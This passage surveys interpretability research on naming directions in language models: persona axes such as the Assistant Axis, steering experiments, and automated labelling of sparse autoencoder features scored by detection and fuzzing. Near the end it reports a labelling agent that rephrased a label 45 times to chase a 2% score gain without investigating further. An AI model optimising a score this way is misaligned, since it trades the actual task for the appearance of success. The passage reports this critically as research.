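Many researchers would reply that the BERT result is mainly a warning about neurons, and that a better method of choosing axes would avoid much of the problem. A 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues, described in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), supports them. It compared two sets of axes built from the same statistics about words. One set came from singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, and the other from a method that produces sparse, non-negative values. The two sets predicted people's behaviour and brain activity about equally well, but in a test of how well people could interpret the axes, precision was 46% for singular value decomposition and 92% for the sparse method. The difference therefore probably came from the choice of axes and not from how much information they held. However, the experiment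 didn't use activations from a network like BERT.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compares learned features with random directions. The learned features had better label scores. They kept their lead, especially in early layers, when the researchers tested labels only on randomly chosen text, without adding the top examples. All the scores fell in this harder test, perhaps partly because a random sample contains few texts that activate a rare feature strongly.

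The comparison with untrained networks also looks very different for chess. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained a network on records of chess games. The moves determine where every piece is, so the researchers could check the autoencoder's features against the actual positions.

| Measure, where 1 is perfect | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
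| Single features that match properties of the board | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Reconstruction of the board from features | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Heap and colleagues suggest that their own results differ because many concepts in language correspond to rare words, so a random network preserves them automatically. A chess concept such as a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, does not correspond to any particular move in the record. A network therefore has to compute it, which a network with random weights does not do.

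Some chess properties are easier to predict from the random network's activations. Classifiers trained on them scored 0.89 for castling rights, which depend on whether the king and rook have moved. Players tend to lose these rights as a game goes on, so the number of moves is a good predictor. Without the random network for comparison, a score of 0.89 would have looked like evidence that the trained network had learned the rule.

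Learned axes also differ from random ones in how they affect the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that changing learned features in late layers often affected the output in ways that a language model could explain, while the effects of random features remained uninterpretable even there.

Shi and colleagues cite a related result for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. When researchers tried to control the model's choice by editing only a few features, autoencoders with random decoder directions did markedly worse than trained ones. But Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with restricted decoders did as well as trained ones on another editing test, where the goal is to change one fact about a city without changing others.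 Editing tests therefore need a random control as much as labels do.

A better axis may carry a global concept, but people who see its top examples from only one narrow corpus can still name it too narrowly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that the BERT illusion arises partly from the choice of corpus and partly because annotators looked only at highly activating inputs. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences with song titles, including the ten that activate a neuron most. The label "song titles" fits those ten, but the other 990 could have ordinary activations. Checking them would expose the problem without a second corpus.

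*Position* (2026), a paper on how the study of training can improve interpretability, recommends a test that deals with both sources. Researchers change the data so that the proposed concept no longer occurs together with the other possible explanations, then check whether the label still predicts the scores. For neuron 221 and the label "historical events with dates", they could write sentences about dated events in the style of each of the other corpora, and sentences with the same styles and dates but no event. The sentences about events should score higher in every style if the neuron responds to historical events, and about the same as the others if it responds to the dates alone.

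## Persona axes in language models named from the roles at each end

The sentences used to label neuron 221 came from corpora collected for other purposes. Researchers can instead create inputs that differ in the property they want to study, as Lu and colleagues did for the characters a language model can play. Developers train chatbots to answer as a helpful AI assistant, but the same model can also answer as a judge, a pirate or a ghost if asked. The researchers looked for the main ways these characters differ in a model's activations and named the resulting axes from the roles at both ends.

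### From 275 roles to a few axes

The researchers studied three models with public weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help draw up 275 roles, such as "gamer" and "hive", and five instructions for playing each one. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would probably answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work.

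Each model answered every question under each of a role's five instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role. A language model judged whether each answer fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the fully in-character answers, and separately over those of the partly in-character answers. One role could therefore have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They required at least ten answers for each vector, which left 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

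It matters that every role answered the same questions. As a simplification, suppose that the activation for an answer is the sum of a part that depends on the question, a part c that depends on the role, and noise. Over many answers, the noise nearly averages out and the question part becomes the same constant q̄ for every role i:

r_i ≈ q̄ + c_i

Subtracting the mean of all the role vectors removes q̄ and leaves the differences between roles. The researchers applied principal component analysis to these differences and needed four components to account for 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

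To interpret a component, Lu and colleagues ranked the roles by cosine similarity with it, which ignores vector length, instead of by projection score. For example, a role at (5, 5) has a higher score on the first axis than one at (3, 0.5), but a lower cosine (0.71 versus 0.99). The roles at the ends of their lists therefore differ from the average mainly along that component, which should make the axis easier to name.

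### Naming an axis from five roles at each end

The researchers named the components by hand, with some help from a language model, and listed the five roles at each end. For some components, the table gives four of the five roles.

| Component | One end | Other end | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Qwen | bohemian, wanderer, trickster, actor | evaluator, reviewer, analyst, consultant | role-playing ↔ Assistant-like |
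| First, Llama | ghost, hermit, leviathan, bard | interpreter, tutor, reviewer, consultant | role-playing ↔ Assistant-like |
| Second, Qwen | swarm, hive, egregore (a collective spirit), purist | procrastinator, amateur, teenager, influencer | collective ↔ individual |
| Third, Qwen | caregiver, counselor, empath, healer | hacker, spy, saboteur, robot | empathetic ↔ blunt? |
| Third, Llama | idealist, survivor, evangelist, altruist | robot, mathematician, virus, void | passionate ↔ robotic? |
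| Third, Gemma | archaeologist, collector, composer, philosopher | teacher, tutor, instructor, teenager | solitary ↔ relational? |

The first axis was easy to name because one end looks similar in all three models. The roles there, such as evaluator, analyst and consultant, involve much the same work as a chatbot does. The roles at the other end vary more, but a chatbot would have to behave very differently from usual to play any of them.

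The third axis is harder to name, and Lu and colleagues put a question mark after all three of its labels. The roles at Qwen's "blunt" end are hacker, spy, saboteur, smuggler and robot. Spies and saboteurs depend on concealment, so "blunt" fits them poorly. "Caring versus criminal" would fit every role except the robot, and "warm versus cold" might fit them all, but ten roles are too few to decide between these labels.

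Short lists can also change a great deal when the axis barely moves. Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's answers through the *base* version of the model, which Google had trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The first three components of the two versions had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and the researchers describe them as nearly identical. Yet for each component, the two lists of ten extreme roles have only three roles in common. On the third component, one list runs from archaeologists and naturalists to teachers. The other runs from a simulacrum, a virus and an avatar to a mechanic, a procrastinator and a fool. "Solitary versus relational" suits the first list but not the second. Many roles near the ends probably have almost the same cosine, so a small tilt of the axis can reshuffle the top five. (The appendix's lists for the base model match the main table's lists for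 the ordinary one, so one of the tables is probably mislabelled. The comparison is the same either way.)

Some components may have no clear meaning. *Flow Matching with In-Context Priors for Out-of-Distribution Brain Dynamics* (2026), a study of brain activity, applied principal component analysis to written descriptions of experimental tasks and examined the top four and bottom four items on each component. The first component ran from understanding language to moving the hands and feet. The researchers could name every component except the fourth of the five, which had no clear boundary, so they left it out of their figure.

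Components are easier to name when a theory already has names for them. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied the same analysis to 171 emotions in a base Gemma model. The first component ran from optimistic and cheerful to terrified, and the second from playful and outraged to nostalgic and serene. These correspond to pleasantness and arousal, two dimensions that psychologists have long used to describe emotions. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the researchers chose a few emotions in advance to decide which end to call positive.

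### Evidence for the first label

If an axis reflects something general about characters, other models should rank the roles similarly. For each component, Lu and colleagues took the roles' cosines with that component and correlated them between models.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
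| Third | 0.56 | close to 0 |

The first component is very similar across the models. The second is also similar in Qwen and Llama, but Gemma's has a different label, "informal versus systematic". Gemma's third component is almost unrelated to the third component in either of the other two models.

High agreement between models does not show which label is right. "Fantasy versus office work" would also describe the first ranking, and the agreement would be just as high.

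A better test is to project an input that wasn't used to compute the axis. Lu and colleagues had the models answer the 240 questions as themselves and projected the average activation onto the first ten components. They scaled each component so that the lowest-scoring role was at 0 and the highest at 1. The default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the other nine. If its position on an axis were random and uniform, it would be within 0.03 of an end 6% of the time. With ten axes, this would happen on at least one 46% of the time, but the roles had already given a reason to single out the first component.

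This evidence is good but does not rule out the alternative label, because a chatbot answering as itself also sounds more like an office worker than a ghost. The role vectors also included averages of answers in which the model still identified as an AI, so they differed partly in how far the model had stopped being the Assistant. That would make an axis tracking this difference more likely to appear.

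Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles. The first component again had traits expected of an assistant at one end, such as "conscientious" and "calm", and traits such as "flippant" and "bitter" at the other. The later components agreed much better across models than they had for roles. Correlations between models for the first three components were all at least 0.70, and the correlation between Qwen and Llama for the third was 0.91. Traits may produce clearer axes because each is a single property, whereas a role such as bard combines several, such as being poetic, musical and medieval. The researchers also computed each trait vector by subtracting answers that avoided the trait from answers that showed it, which cancels much of what the answers share.

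### Replacing the component with a direct contrast

For the rest of their study, Lu and colleagues replaced the first component with a difference of means:

a = d − (1/n) Σ r_i

Here d is the average activation of the default Assistant, the r_i are the n fully in-character role vectors, and a is called the *Assistant Axis*. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model and above 0.60 at all layers. Random directions would match far less closely, but a cosine of 0.71 still means an angle of about 45 degrees.

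The two directions differ because a component follows the spread among the roles, whereas the contrast runs from the average role to the Assistant. Suppose four roles lie at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the Assistant lies at (0, 4). The roles vary most from left to right, so the first component is horizontal. The average role is at (0, 0), so the contrast is vertical. Along the first component, the Assistant is exactly midway between the two most extreme roles.

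The result was similar in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model in the same family. Its first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and the default Assistant was not at either end, so the label from the other models would have been wrong here. Lu and colleagues therefore advise researchers who study other models to use the contrast, which has the Assistant at one end by construction. In the abstract of the conference version, they no longer describe the axis as the leading component.

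However, the contrast gives a clear meaning only to the Assistant end. The other end is the average of whatever roles the researchers included, so they still had to look at examples to describe it. In Qwen, the traits furthest from the Assistant included "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic".

### Steering as a test of the label

If the axis separates the Assistant from other characters, then pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant end should make it take on roles more completely. Lu and colleagues tested this by steering the activation h of every token at a middle layer:

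h ← h + αa

A negative α moves the model away from the Assistant. The researchers set the strength relative to the typical size of activations at that layer.

One experiment used 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, because unsteered models usually play these while still identifying as an AI. Each role had four instructions, each paired with five questions such as "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?", for 1,000 combinations. A language model then classified each answer as coming from the Assistant or from a human, nonhuman or mystical character.

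In all three models, steering away from the Assistant increased the share of answers given as another character. The kind of character depended on the model:

- Qwen most often became human. When it had the role of a debugger and was asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen", but after steering it became Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. As an economist, it described being born in São Paulo.
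- Gemma preferred nonhuman identities.
- Llama was the most likely to take on a new character, with an even split between human and nonhuman ones.

This is better evidence for the label than the Assistant's position on the axis is, because the alternative label, "fantasy versus office work", would not lead us to expect a debugger with an invented name and career.

Stronger steering made the models write in a theatrical, mystical style, whatever role they had. Gemma, playing a judge, described itself as "the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Llama, playing a planner, gave its name as Ka'zion after pausing to consult the cosmos. The label "role-playing" does not suggest this style, but the extreme examples hinted at it, since the lists of roles include bards, prophets and ghosts.

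The style might also come partly from pushing activations far outside their normal range. Steering equally strongly along random directions would help separate this effect from that of the axis itself.

Another possibility is that the axis combines two changes, so that steering along it both weakens the Assistant's identity and turns on an immersed way of writing. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to compare a smaller Gemma model answering as the Assistant, playing a character and writing a story. They found features that switch the model into this immersed writing, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode. When users expressed strong emotions, the mode sometimes appeared even in the Assistant's answers and made them theatrical. They regard the mode as a counterpart of movement along the Assistant Axis.

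Their results also make the opposition in the label look too simple. At the three layers they examined, the Assistant and role-playing settings shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features, while the Assistant and story settings shared only 1, 7 and 4. This model therefore keeps much of the Assistant when it plays a character.

In base models, "helpful professional" would be a better label for the direction than "Assistant", since nobody had yet trained these models to be assistants. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the Assistant end and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to", collecting 400 continuations for each phrase and steering strength. The steered models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as having a religious or spiritual purpose.

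### How the choice of inputs affects the axes

A component can only reflect differences among the roles researchers include, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of roles matters. They used the same 240 questions with 75 roles at five levels of social scale, from individuals (such as a worried parent) to national and global figures (such as the president of the World Bank).

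The first component now ran from small to large social scale. In Qwen 3 32B, one of the three models that Lu and colleagues had studied, this component accounted for 46% of the variance and had a cosine of 0.98 with the difference between large-scale and small-scale roles. In the two smaller models for which Qin and colleagues report the comparison, the scale direction had cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant direction. Qin and colleagues describe social scale as a basic part of how models represent roles. Their tests suggest that models track social scale, but it was the first component largely because Qin and colleagues had chosen roles that differ in scale.

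The researchers also steered models along the scale direction, and a language model rated the answers from 1 for individual concerns to 5 for society-wide ones. On questions that invited local answers, Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 2.00 to 3.17. On general questions about social policy, Qwen3-8B's rose only from 4.90 to 4.98, because its answers were already close to the maximum. A steering test can therefore miss the effect of a correctly labelled direction. Steering can also damage the output. When the researchers steered Llama towards individual concerns on the general questions, 42.5% of its answers degenerated.

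People can also label the same axis differently when they see different kinds of input. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations between their models and other language models playing users. The models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The researchers then grouped 15,000 user messages by meaning to see which groups came before the highest and lowest scores. Technical questions and requests for well-defined tasks kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away. Someone who saw only these messages might label the axis "practical versus emotional", much as people labeled BERT's neuron 221 differently depending on the corpus.

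Principal components must also be at right angles to each other, although the properties that people would name often occur together. Suppose the directions for "Assistant-like" (u) and "systematic" (w) both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. If the first component is u, the part of w left for later components is

w − 0.6u

A role scores high on this remainder if it is more systematic than you would expect from its resemblance to the Assistant. The roles at the ends could therefore be odd mixtures that "systematic" describes only roughly.

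When components explain similar amounts of variance, small changes in the data can rotate them into each other. This may affect the second and third components in the emotion study, which explained 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. It could also partly explain why the third persona components differ so much between models. The models might still share a space spanned by several components even if the individual axes do not match.

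Most variation in activations during ordinary use has little to do with persona. Lu and colleagues measured activations for 18,777 chat responses and found that the persona components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model. They suggest that much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the response. The first few components explain 70% of the variance only among role averages, from which the analysis has already removed most other variation.

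### One label in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues derived the Assistant Axis from English answers. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen 3 32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The English axis from this smaller set had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

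The other languages' axes had cosines with the English one ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Random error accounts for little of the difference. Two separate English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886. If the errors in different runs are independent, the cosine between the underlying Swahili and English directions is about

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

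Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. The average cosine was 0.85 for the most common group of languages, 0.78 for the middle group and 0.58 for the least common. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of 0.62 despite being common online. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's Chinese assistant persona may place more weight on following rules, but they couldn't test this without access to the training data. They also used machine translations that native speakers had not checked.

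The label may still suit most of these axes, because the Jacobian lens, which interprets a direction through the words it makes a model more likely to produce, gave "recommendations" or "policies" as the first word in 26 languages. But "Assistant-like" then names a family of related directions rather than one, and a score on the English axis can mean something different in another language. For example, the default Assistant lay further towards the role-playing end of the English axis in less common languages. The persona might be weaker in those languages, or the English axis might measure it less well.

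### What persona space could show about minds

Philosophers have used this work to ask what, if anything, in a language model could count as a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider whether such a mind might be the model as it runs in a single conversation, or something tied to a persona. They draw on a theory described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), that models learn to simulate many characters from text and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

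Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways personas could mark the boundaries of minds. In the first, a mind is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active, so a complete change of persona would bring a new mind. In the second, a mind is the set of mechanisms that operates whenever a given persona is active, so the same mind could appear in many conversations. One objection to the first view is that the new persona can still access beliefs and intentions formed under the old one. Another is that people's personalities can change radically without anyone concluding that a different person has taken their place.

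Both views require personas to be distinct regions that a model tends to settle into. The principal components do not show this, because roles could be spread smoothly along every axis with no boundaries between them. Beckmann and Butlin look for boundaries in other evidence, such as the finding that models trained on different kinds of harmful advice develop similar "evil" personas. They call the evidence that personas occupy a space with few dimensions "promising but still limited", since it comes from one study of 275 roles. The number of dimensions also depends on the roles chosen and on the averaging, which removes most differences between individual answers.

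They ran two small experiments of their own that bear on the label of the Assistant Axis, using a conversation in which Qwen gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. In the first, they kept the model near the Assistant end whenever it was writing. This hardly changed its position on the axis while it was reading the user's messages. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during those messages. If so, "Assistant-like" describes the direction only when the model is writing. Lu and colleagues averaged only the tokens the model wrote to find the direction.

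In the second experiment, they moved the activations stored from the model's earlier answers towards the Assistant end and left the text of the conversation unchanged. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. A language model also rated, from 0 to 9, how strongly the answers to 12 other questions expressed the conscious persona, and the edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1. The experiment covers only one conversation, but it supports the causal reading of the label without steering the new answers themselves.

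## Sparse autoencoder features labelled from the text that activates them most

Researchers studying persona axes had only a few components per model to name, so they could do it by hand. A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. At one minute per feature, even the smaller number would take a person about 270 hours. Language models therefore write most feature labels, and usually test them too.

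### From passages to a label

A feature's page on a site such as Neuronpedia shows the passages that activate the feature most, with stronger shading on the words that activate it most. Researchers can also look at passages that activate the feature less strongly and at the words it makes the model more likely to produce. A person can then label the feature much as Liu and Han's annotators labelled their axes.

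Paulo, Mallen and colleagues automated this labelling in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and many later studies build on their method. They collected activations over ten million tokens of web text. For each feature, they prompted the language model Llama 3.1 70B with 40 passages of 32 tokens, in which they marked the active tokens and listed their activations. The model then wrote a short description of the pattern. They estimated that a million labels would cost $200.

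In an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer of Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of features were never active in the ten million tokens, so there were no passages to label them from. The share was this high partly because the researchers had cut the text into pieces of 256 tokens. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, only 5% were never active.

### One feature from label to test

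The choice of passages can change a feature's label. For one feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, a labelling model given only the top passages produced a label about the concept of a buffer, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". When given passages from the whole range of activation, it produced a longer label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the heroine of a television series. The feature apparently activated most strongly on passages about buffers and more weakly on passages containing other words that begin with "buff".

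Paulo and colleagues tested labels by *detection*. A language model, the judge, reads the label and five passages at a time, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In the main experiments, the judge saw 200 passages per feature, 100 that did not activate it and 10 from each of ten bands of activation strength. For the buffer feature, the judge was right 74% of the time with the short label and 93% with the longer one.

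Few random passages mention buffers, so suppose that the judge correctly rejected all 100 passages that left the feature silent. It must then have recognized 48 of the 100 activating passages with the short label and 86 with the longer one:

(48 + 100) / 200 = 74%

(86 + 100) / 200 = 93%

On this assumption, the short label misses about half of the passages that activate the feature, although it seems to fit the strongest examples well.

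A second test, *fuzzing*, checks individual words. The judge sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marks are on the words where the feature is active. In some passages, the researchers marked other words at random. The short buffer label scored 80% and the longer one 95%.

Detection and fuzzing can give very different results for the same label. One feature's label, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 90% in fuzzing but only 43% in detection. When the words "is needed" were marked, the judge could match them to the label. Without the marks, the label did little to help the judge tell passages apart, because most passages contain a verb of this kind.

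The top passages sometimes produce a better label than passages from the whole range. For another feature, the labelling model used the top passages to write a label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 89% in both detection and fuzzing. When given passages from the whole range, it wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 54% in detection and 57% in fuzzing, close to guessing.

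Across more than 500 features, the choice of passages made only a small difference to the median scores:

| Passages shown to the labelling model | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the whole range | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal numbers from each band | 77% | 74% | 68% |
| Top passages only | 73% | 72% | 70% |
| None (a random label) | 51% | 51% | 51% |

The embedding score measures how well a small model separates activating passages from others by their similarity to the label. Labels from top passages did best on this score and worst on the other two. They were better at excluding text that didn't activate the feature, but they missed more of the weakly activating passages. Scores varied much more between features than between sampling methods. With equal numbers of passages from each band, the middle half of features had fuzzing scores between 69% and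 87%.

The test also favours labels written from the whole range of activations, because its passages come from the same range. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, made this point about similar results in 2024. Someone who only wants to know what a feature's strongest activations mean may still prefer a label based on the top passages.

### Labels that are too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing

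A label has high *recall* if it fits most of the passages that activate the feature, and high *precision* if most of the passages it fits activate the feature. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" fits every activating passage but also many others, so it is too broad. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses the passages with "won't".

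Detection exposes narrow labels fairly easily, since half of its passages activate the feature. It is much worse at exposing broad ones. Suppose that one random passage in 2,000 contains the word "stop". The probability that a test with 100 random passages includes the word at all is

1 − (1 − 1/2000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

In the other 95% of such tests, the label "stop" does as well as the correct label.

Equal numbers of activating and other passages also give a misleading picture of ordinary text, because most features are active in less than 0.1% of it. Take a label that fits 90% of activating passages and 10% of the rest. It scores 90% in a balanced test. If the feature is active in one passage per thousand, the label's precision in ordinary text is only

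(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 passages that fit the label would leave the feature silent.

Fuzzing should help with precision, because the wrongly marked words come from passages that do activate the feature. But in EleutherAI's early experiments, the judge mostly failed to recognize wrongly placed marks, even though their positions were random.

A harder test uses *close negatives*, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, such as "The bus will stop here". EleutherAI tried to find them among passages that activate features with similar directions. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead selected negative sentences by similarity, which exposed biases in existing labelling methods. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too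 broad and to fail to describe features that respond to several unrelated things. Their method, which produces labels with separate components and revises them step by step, improved label quality.

Close negatives matter most when a label makes an ambitious claim. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that appeared to represent reasoning because they were more active in text with reasoning than in text without it. They inserted tokens associated with a feature into other text and had a language model search for counterexamples. None of the features they analysed met their criteria for genuine reasoning. Their mathematical analysis suggests that this may be because choosing features by that difference in activity favours simple cues that often accompany reasoning.

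A label based on the text that activates a feature can also miss the feature's effect on the output, which is sometimes easier to understand. One of EleutherAI's example features activates on function words and punctuation marks that have no obvious connection, but the words it promotes include "her", "she" and "herself", so "promotes words for a female person" is a much better description. This description would probably still do badly in detection, because the judge would have to work out from each passage whether the model was about to predict such a word.

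Paulo and colleagues therefore introduced an *intervention score* for labels that describe effects. They steer the model with the feature and measure how much more probable the label becomes to a judge that reads the steered text instead of ordinary output:

S = average of log p(label | steered text) − average of log p(label | ordinary text)

Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some features that look meaningless on their pages may therefore have a clear effect on the output.

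### Features that stay silent on similar text

A label can fit every passage shown for a feature and still predict the feature's activity poorly, because the feature may not activate on similar text elsewhere. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's *sensitivity* as the probability that it activates on text similar to its activating examples. They give the example of a feature that appears to detect harmful requests. If its sensitivity is low, a request may be harmful even when the feature is inactive.

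For each feature, the language model GPT-4.1-mini generated ten new texts similar to 15 passages that activated the feature. The feature's sensitivity was the share of these new texts that also activated it. For example, a feature active on passages about watermelons should also be active on a new sentence about a watermelon-eating contest. The prompt did not include the feature's label, so a bad label could not cause a low score.

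In a large autoencoder, 82 of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Sensitivity here is the share of texts on which a feature was active, estimated from only ten texts per feature. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would be active on five or fewer of the ten about 3% of the time, so chance may account for some of the 82. It would be active on two or fewer less than once in 10,000 tries, which is too rare to explain the 23.

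To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, human annotators compared texts with the feature's own passages without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its passages, compared with 83% of real activating passages. One of the researchers helped with the annotation. Some of the failures may still be due to the way the model wrote the texts. Eight of the features with high interpretability scores did not activate on any of the ten new texts, in three cases possibly because the texts opened with the relevant words and gave no earlier context.

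Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features but kept only 2,061. They excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when the researchers shortened the passages that activated them, so the results cover mostly common and fairly simple features. Among these, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*, in which a general feature such as "maths" doesn't activate when a more specific one such as "algebra" does.

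### Nineteen labels out of fifty

Parkhamchuk and Payne estimated how often automatic labels fail by reviewing them one at a time. They took the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and labelled them with Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. They wanted each label to be short and clear, to cover most of the feature's activations, to allow for weak activations and edge cases, and to mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 fell short:

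- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input of features that seemed to be about the output.
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words for a pattern that the reviewers described in 14.
- Two were wrong. One of these was "short substrings", for a feature active on tokens that end in "u".

The 95% interval for a rate of 19 in 50 runs from 26% to 52%, so the review shows that such failures are common but gives only a rough idea of how common. The rate also depends on the reviewers' demanding standards, since only two of the labels were plainly false. (They also cite Tian and colleagues as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The actual figure for a sensitivity of 0.5 or less was 6%.)

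They then tried two ways of writing better labels. They built an agent, a language model that could steer with a feature, write its own test sentences and revise the feature's label. They also asked interpretability experts to label features with the tools on Neuronpedia. They used all three methods to label the same 27 features.

| Labeller | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |
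| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' labels the best of the three by their own criteria, and suggest that careful qualifications lower a label's score. In one example that supports this, Delphi's label for a feature was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% in detection. The expert's label also included "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. Any passage that contains "so far" fits both labels, and the extra phrases should be rare in random text, so a judge who applied the longer label correctly should have done about as well with it. The judge probably had trouble with the complicated wording.

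They also see the results as weak evidence for another explanation, that many features can't be described cleanly in one sentence, whoever writes it. The best score from any method fell from an average of 92% for features concentrated on one token to 77% for those spread most widely. But this pattern cannot explain why experts did so much worse than Delphi on the same features.

Working towards a score can narrow what a labeller investigates. For one feature, the agent tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain, without investigating further. It also rarely used steering, because a label that described effects on the output would not have raised its detection or fuzzing score.

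### Judging features without labels

A low score can mean that the feature is unclear, the label is bad or the judge misapplied a good label. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, propose dropping the label to avoid this ambiguity. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, after seeing other examples that do. As in the experiments with reference images, the person does not have to put the pattern into words.

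In their *intruder detection* task, a person or a language model sees five passages. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and the task is to find the one that does not. Guessing gives 20%. People were right 64% of the time across 105 features from a small language model, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the highest bands of activation. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in

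(0.64 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 55%

of trials overall. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order as people, with a correlation of 0.83, but usually did worse on them. The correlation between two people who judged the same 40 features was 0.87, based on only three to five trials per feature. The people were the researchers, so outsiders might do worse.

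Part of the success may come from how the passages are marked. The researchers mark where the feature is active in the four activating passages but mark random words in the intruder, so a person might notice that the intruder's marks look arbitrary without knowing what the other passages share. The intruder also comes from text that activates other features and need not resemble the four passages. Intruder detection therefore tests the distinction between "stop" and "stop after don't" no better than random negatives do.

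Testing features without labels ranked them similarly to fuzzing, which depends on labels. People's accuracy at finding intruders correlated at 0.77 with the features' fuzzing scores, but only at 0.48 with their detection scores. A likely reason is that fuzzing and the intruder task both mark individual words, while detection does not.

The task can also show whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different band of activation strength. If strength made no difference, a judge would be right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the odd passage in 51% of trials when it came from the weakest band and the other four came from the strongest. With the bands swapped, it was right only about 13% of the time. The strongest passages evidently share something that makes a weak one stand out, while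 the weakest are too varied for a strong one to stand out among them. This fits the buffer feature, whose strongest passages gave a clear but incomplete label.

Researchers can score how interpretable features are without labelling them, which can help them compare autoencoders or discard unclear features. They still need labels to search thousands of features for a concept or to tell someone else what a feature represents.

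### People and language models as labellers and judges

One person labelled 100 features for Paulo and colleagues, and the labels scored about as well as those from Llama 3.1 70B, with median fuzzing scores of 75% for the person and 76% for the model. A smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, scored 70%. These results suggest that the experts in the later review scored badly because of the kind of labels they wrote, not because people are poor labellers.

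The difference in cost is far larger. Detection with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 for 100,000 features, or about 0.6 cents each. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Having three people check each image in a standard set of 50,000 for a concept costs about $600 for a single label.

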